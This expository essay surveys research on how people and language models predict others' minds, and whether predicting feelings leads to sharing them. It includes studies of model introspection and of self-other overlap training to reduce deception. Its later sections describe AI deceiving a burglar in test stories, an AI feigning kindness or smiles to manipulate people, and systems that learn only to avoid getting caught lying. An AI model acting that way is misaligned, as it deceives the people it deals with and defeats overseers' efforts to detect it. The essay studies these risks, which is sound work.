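Ackerman found that models were worse at judging their own knowledge than at judging the knowledge of others. If they understood others by first understanding themselves, as Goldman thinks people do, they should be at least as good at judging their own. In some rounds of Ackerman's game, the player left the room while others stayed, so the contents of a container might have changed without the player knowing. The player should then have asked their teammate. No model that answered immediately did notably better than chance at this, although people found it as easy as the other tasks.

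To check that the game's rules weren't the problem, Ackerman asked six models direct questions about the same stories. They identified a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time, but were right about their own knowledge only 61.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both got 52.5% on the questions about themselves. Some models reached human level in the game when they could reason in writing, and they tended to do better when they referred to the player as "I" instead of "you", up to a point.

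However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the story described changes that a teammate had missed but didn't mention those the player might have missed. The model had to realize that something could have happened that it hadn't read about. "You" was also only a role in the game. The result may reflect difficulty reasoning about missing information more than difficulty reasoning about the self. Still, the model resembles the predictor imagined earlier, which had a good theory of Steve's internal states but might not see that its own states were of the same kind.

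Other experiments tested whether models have access to information about themselves that outsiders lack. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained GPT-4o to make the same predictions using records of Llama's behavior. Llama was correct 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8%. Llama's advantage may reflect introspection, or Llama may have worked out its answer internally and then reported on it, much as a person can predict their answer to a sum by doing the sum. This second process requires no awareness of one's own states. The advantage also disappeared on more complex tasks.

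In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tried a more direct test. He inserted into a model the pattern of internal activity that normally goes with a certain concept, then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and named the concept about 20% of the time. It could not have inferred the concept from its own earlier words, in the way Carruthers thinks people interpret themselves, because it named the concept before writing anything that revealed it. But such an unreliable ability would be a poor foundation for understanding other people, and models predict people far more reliably than they detect inserted concepts.

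### What models owe to human writing

These language models learned about human psychology from text written by people, including novels, diaries, arguments, advice columns and psychology papers. Many of these explain what people think and why they act, and the training text probably also included versions of the false-belief task. The models' success therefore doesn't show that a mind unlike ours could model us without learning from human descriptions, which may themselves owe a great deal to simulation. If a novelist wrote a jealous husband by imagining being jealous, a model that learns from her novel benefits from her use of her own mind.

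*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott and colleagues, 2026) used 41 language models to estimate how much of people's success at false-belief tasks could come from patterns in language. Larger models were more sensitive to what a character would know, but language patterns did not fully account for people's sensitivity. The finding that language may explain part of this ability fits what we know about blind and deaf children, who seem to learn much about minds from conversation. The rest could come from simulation, built-in knowledge or years of dealing with others face to face.

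A cleaner test would need a system that learned about people only by observing them, with no access to language. Rabinowitz's network learned this way, but from agents on a grid rather than people. Centaur does not qualify because Binz and colleagues built it from a model already trained on vast amounts of human writing.

Yudkowsky claimed that an AI could find a model of the human mind without using its own. Language models are weak evidence for this, because people wrote so much of the material the models learn from. They are better evidence that a system can use such material without a human body or childhood. Any newcomer that wanted to predict us, including the aliens in Armstrong's example, could also read what we have written.

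## Whether predicting feelings leads to sharing them

Knowing that someone is suffering, feeling something like her suffering and being moved to help her are three different things. A newcomer that had learned about grief from our novels might predict exactly what a widow will do and feel nothing for her. Danziger's patients knew that other people were in pain although they had never felt pain themselves. Someone who does come to feel another person's distress may only want to get away from it rather than help.

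Envy and schadenfreude show that a person can know what someone else feels without sharing the feeling or wanting to help. Heyes (2018), in *Empathy is not in our genes*, counts a response as empathy only if another person's emotion causes it and it resembles that emotion. An envious man is unhappy because his neighbor is happy, so he responds to the neighbor's feelings without sharing them. Schadenfreude depends on judging the other person's feelings correctly. A man who dislikes Alice and hates swimming will get no pleasure from watching her swim if he knows that she loves it.

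In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that someone can be very good at imagining herself in another person's position and use this skill to capture and torture him. Byrnes calls this kind of imagining "empathetic simulation" and thinks people can do it with any motive or with none. So even if people predict each other by simulation, something else has to explain why they often care about the people they simulate.

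### A short step for evolution

In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky uses "empathy" for predicting someone by simulation and "sympathy" for sharing their feelings, such as smiling when they smile and hurting when they hurt. He suggests that sympathy may have begun among relatives. A mother who winces whenever her child does will help with hunger, cold and injury, and what relatives wanted was usually related to their chances of having descendants.

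According to Yudkowsky, brains already mirrored other people to predict them, so evolution needed only a small change to make people feel pleased or hurt by what they mirrored. Evolution could instead have produced an abstract desire for one's relatives to get what they want, but a brain would then have needed some definition of "wanting". Sharing feelings later also helped people make allies. Vampire bats have an urge to share blood with bats that share with them, but an animal that is pleased whenever its allies are pleased will do them many more kinds of favor.

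An AI that predicted people with a separate model would have no mirroring that could lead it to share their feelings. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips but has to deal with people to get them. It would treat people as complicated machines with buttons, and it might display a smile to make them more helpful.

This is a plausible story about human beings, though it would be hard to test. Its conclusion about AI is narrower than it sounds, because it rules out only one route to sympathy. Designers can also give a system concern for others directly, as Railton suggested. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes agents that have one model of themselves and a separate model, built in the same way, of the agent they are dealing with. They use the second model to predict how the other agent will respond. They then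 score each possible action by combining its result for themselves with its result for the other:

G = (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other

λ (lambda) sets how much the other agent's result counts. At 0 the agent considers only itself, and at 0.5 it gives both results equal weight. If the designers use two separate weights instead, they can make the weight on the other agent's result negative, and the agent then acts out of spite. The agent can predict equally well in every case, because its predictions don't determine the weight.

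### How sympathy might arise by default

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy arises without a special evolutionary step, in any animal or machine that learns in a certain way what is good for it. He uses "empathy" to mean feeling another's emotions and responding to them as if they were one's own, which includes much of what Yudkowsky calls sympathy.

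An animal gets its basic rewards and punishments from a few things, such as food and pain. It can't try every situation to find out how rewarding each one is, so it learns a reward model, which estimates the reward from the animal's internal representation of the situation. It needs these estimates to plan, because planning means judging situations it has only imagined.

The representations come from a world model, which the animal learns by predicting what it will see, hear and feel. An efficient world model represents eating in much the same way whoever is doing it. Separate concepts for self and others would take at least twice as much storage and twice as much experience to learn. The reward model estimates similar rewards for similar representations, so an animal that has learned that eating is good will also place some value on another animal's eating, from which it gains nothing. Millidge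 calls this a misgeneralization, and thinks that evolution later strengthened it towards offspring and allies and weakened it towards rivals.

If Millidge is right, animals should respond more strongly to others that are more like them. People do empathize more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to ours. Concern for others should also be common among mammals. Millidge cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. These findings fit his account, but they also fit Yudkowsky's, since an animal's relatives and allies tend to be similar to it.

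Millidge agrees with Yudkowsky that being good at predicting people does not lead to caring about them. Millidge argues that concern for others comes from a learned reward model that works on shared representations. An AI with both might come to care about people to some degree, even if its designers had given it a purely selfish goal.

He is cautious about how far this would go. An AI that learned from human writing might represent human experiences much as it represents its own, but it would have no human body and could copy itself. A commenter on his essay doubts that an AI would have anything like pain in common with us. If it didn't, it would do better to represent people and itself separately. The commenter adds that caring by default would not make anyone look for occasions to care. For example, he expects that watching hamburgers being made would put him off them, but he likes them,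 so he avoids thinking about it.

### Tofu, feta and cookies

Byrnes thinks Millidge's argument fails even for humans. Tofu and feta look alike, and people eat both with a fork, but nobody comes to like feta because they like tofu. Byrnes argues that adults should find it as easy to separate eating tofu themselves from watching their friend Ahmed eat it as they do to separate their feelings about the two foods, since only eating it fills them up. A world model would be useless if it could not tell these situations apart, and if it can, the reward model can learn a different value for each.

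The comparison with cheese shows only that people can separate similar things. Byrnes also has an argument that they will. Suppose someone has learned to expect a reward of 10 from eating a cookie, and because of the overlap she also expects a reward of 2 when her friend Joe is about to eat one. Joe eats his cookie and she gets nothing. Her brain now has an error to correct. In a standard model of learning, it corrects a fixed fraction of the error each time:

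new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 0, the value of Joe's cookie falls from 2 to 1.8 the first time and to 1.62 the second. After n cookies it is 2 × 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.70 after ten and 0.24 after twenty. The value of her own cookie stays at 10, because she gets the reward she expected.

The calculation treats the two values as separate. If they share part of a representation, each cookie she eats will push the value of Joe's cookies back up a little, and her pleasure in his will fade more slowly. It will still fade as long as she can tell the two cases apart, because some set of values then predicts both rewards correctly. Byrnes therefore accepts that a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he expects the feeling to disappear early in life.

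Adults do care about each other, so either the correction does not happen or something counteracts it. Replying to Byrnes in the comments on his essay, Millidge says that some of the correction does happen, since people who often see suffering or pleasure become less sensitive to it. To explain why the rest does not, he suggests that when the reward model responds to another person's state, some other brain region might check whether that person is a friend or an enemy and return a real reward or punishment. If the brain gave a reward of 2 whenever a friend ate a cookie, there would be no error and the value would stay at 2. If it gave a punishment when an enemy ate one, the result would be something like envy.

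This would solve the problem, but a region that identifies friends and rewards their happiness is a special mechanism for sympathy, and Millidge had set out to show that sympathy could arise without one. He can still explain where the original signal comes from.

Byrnes's own explanation is that the brain can detect when a thought is an empathetic simulation and then withhold the error signal, though he said at the time that he did not know how. He accepts that thinking about one's own happiness and thinking about Ahmed's will always involve some of the same neurons, and that evolution may have built our social instincts partly from this overlap. The two accounts are now quite close, since in both, empathy starts from this overlap and an evolved mechanism makes it last.

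Wincing at another person's pain may need less explanation than sympathy. Byrnes still cringes when he sees someone unexpectedly punched in the stomach. He points out that tensing one's stomach takes almost no effort and is worth doing unnecessarily fifty times to be ready for one real blow, so the brain has little reason to unlearn the reaction. The brain has more reason to unlearn sympathy, which leads people to make drastic changes to their lives for others.

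A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes that the reward is often not zero. Small children depend on other people, and being nice to people generally brings benefits, so a child may learn to value others' happiness simply because it predicts her own. Byrnes answers that such a person would betray you as soon as being nice stopped benefiting them. He argues that people drop other habits when their situation changes. For example, he grew up knowing that he was not allowed to drive, but began driving without hesitation once he was old enough.

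Matthew Barnett, another participant, replies that people turn some useful habits into moral principles, perhaps because others are more likely to trust someone who thinks stealing is really wrong. Byrnes objects that using a bookmark is also a useful habit, yet nobody thinks it is wrong not to use one. He thinks people have an innate drive to follow the norms of those they admire. Barnett's suggestion about trust would explain why people moralize about stealing but not about bookmarks, but it may also require an innate tendency to treat some rules as moral.

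### Learning and unlearning contagion

Heyes's work suggests another way the reward might not be zero. She studies emotional contagion, in which one person's feeling automatically produces a similar feeling in someone else. Heyes argues that people learn it by association. A baby hears her own crying while she feels distressed, so the sound becomes linked to the feeling. She can't see her own face, so she needs other people to form the same kind of link for facial expressions. Her parents imitate her smiles and frowns, and later she sees people react to the same events as she does, as fans do at a soccer match.

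Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, which many researchers take as a sign that contagion is innate. But newborns cry less at the cries of older babies, and there is some evidence that they cry most at recordings of themselves. This pattern would be expected if they had learned the response from hearing themselves cry. Rats and mice freeze when they see another animal receive a shock, but only if they have received shocks themselves.

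People can unlearn what they have learned by association. In 1982 Basil Englis and colleagues repeatedly paired the sight of someone in distress with a pleasant experience for the observer. After only 16 trials, the observers' measured facial and bodily responses indicated indifference or reactions that the researchers called "envious" and "sadistic". Doctors also show a weaker brain response than other people to the sight of someone in pain, and the difference appears after about a tenth of a second. Heyes thinks this is too early for the doctors to be calming a reaction they have already had. They may instead be paying less attention to the pain, or they may have unlearned the reaction.

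These findings support Byrnes's claim that experience can train such responses away. They also suggest why it usually doesn't. People who live together are often happy or frightened at the same moment, which repeatedly reinforces the association. In the cookie example, Joe and his friend would often eat cookies together. Contagion could then last into adulthood without any mechanism to protect it, though it would depend on whom people spend time with. Heyes accordingly warns that exposure to callous behavior can undermine contagion.

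Contagion is only the sharing of a feeling. On Heyes's account, slower processes then shape the response according to who the other person is and what has worked before, and may lead someone to comfort the other person, avoid her or make things worse. Engineers have used similar learning to build a robot that matches a caregiver's expressions. While the caregiver imitated its face, the robot learned to associate her expressions with its own internal states. Afterwards it responded to her smile or frown with the matching expression and state, though this does not imply that it would help her.

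### Training systems to represent self and other alike

Some AI researchers have tried to produce the overlap deliberately. To deceive someone, a system has to treat what it tells her differently from what it tells itself. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, reasoned that a language model would deceive less if it represented itself and others more similarly.

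The researchers gave models pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one pair, the first prompt asked the model which room it would suggest to itself if it wanted to steal an item, and the second asked which room it would suggest to Bob if he wanted to steal it. The researchers measured how much the model's internal activity differed between the two prompts and adjusted the model to reduce that difference. They then tested the model on a story in which it and a burglar called Bob both want an expensive object, and Bob asks which room the object is in. They counted the answer as deceptive if the model sent Bob to the room with the cheap object.

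| Model | Before training | Told to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training | Escape room, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma (27 billion) | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

The figures are rates of deception. The last two columns cover new stories, about a treasure hunt and a search for a key, in which all three models had deceived Bob at least 98% of the time before training. The two larger models became honest there too, while the smallest hardly changed in the treasure hunt. Their scores on a general test of ability fell by about 5% at most. They could also still say where Bob believed an object was when they had seen it somewhere else, although CalmeRys now got this wrong about 5% of the time. So the training had not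 simply made them confuse Bob with themselves.

These striking results have a less interesting explanation. A model asked which room it would suggest to itself should pick the one with the expensive object. Training it to process the question about Bob in the same way pushes it towards giving him the same answer, and all the tests involved a similar choice. Honesty towards Bob also doesn't indicate sympathy, since someone who cared about the owner of the house might well have lied to Bob.

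The amount of overlap the training produced is also uncertain. In Gemma, the measure that the researchers used for the other models showed no significant change, and they found a reduction only in a different part of the network. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticizes the method for relying on intuition and on correctly identifying which internal activity represents self and other. Byrnes's argument about error signals also suggests that if later training rewarded a model for keeping the expensive object, it could teach the model to tell itself and Bob apart again.

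### Whether capable systems would be ruthless

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends his argument to artificial superintelligence, or ASI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He has in mind "brain-like" systems, which learn a model of the world, plan with it and learn from rewards. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that can invent new sciences or run companies for years must have some way of finding actions that work.
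2. In practice there are only two ways. It can imitate people, or it can search for whatever actions bring about the results it wants.
3. Imitation can't take it far beyond what people have already done, so a superintelligence would have to rely on search.
4. A system that searches for whatever achieves its goal will be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it.
5. Nobody yet knows how to prevent it.

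In the fourth step, for example, a system meant to make people happy might drug them, and one that loses reward for lying might learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes does not apply this argument to today's language models. He thinks their abilities come almost entirely from imitating people, and they are mostly not ruthless because the people they imitate are not.

Critics object that humans also plan and pursue goals, and have built a civilization, without being ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave us social instincts, and that an AI would need some equivalent. The objection still matters because it shows that a capable agent can also care about others.

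Other critics question the third step. They point out that developers already train language models with rewards as well as imitation, and that a system that began by imitating people might keep humanlike goals as it became more capable. They add that a very good imitation of people would also imitate how they invent things. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment about millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. To make scientific progress, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to choose ideas by what the ideas achieved, and that over the centuries this selection would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

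One critic compares an AI to a man who only pretends to care about his friends. Such a man usually fares badly because people see through him, and developers can watch an AI much more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes thinks a capable enough AI could act as a kind person would for as long as doing so benefited it, so rewarding good behavior would not select for real concern. Whether he is right depends partly on whether developers can tell real concern from feigned concern by looking inside the system.

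Byrnes argues well that being able to plan and predict would not produce concern for people. His argument that concern acquired by imitation would disappear is weaker, because it relies on a guess about how future systems will learn. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers what reward function, training and tests might give a brain-like AI social drives like ours. If he is right about why adults still care when a friend gets a cookie and they get nothing, the designers would also have to stop the AI from unlearning those drives.
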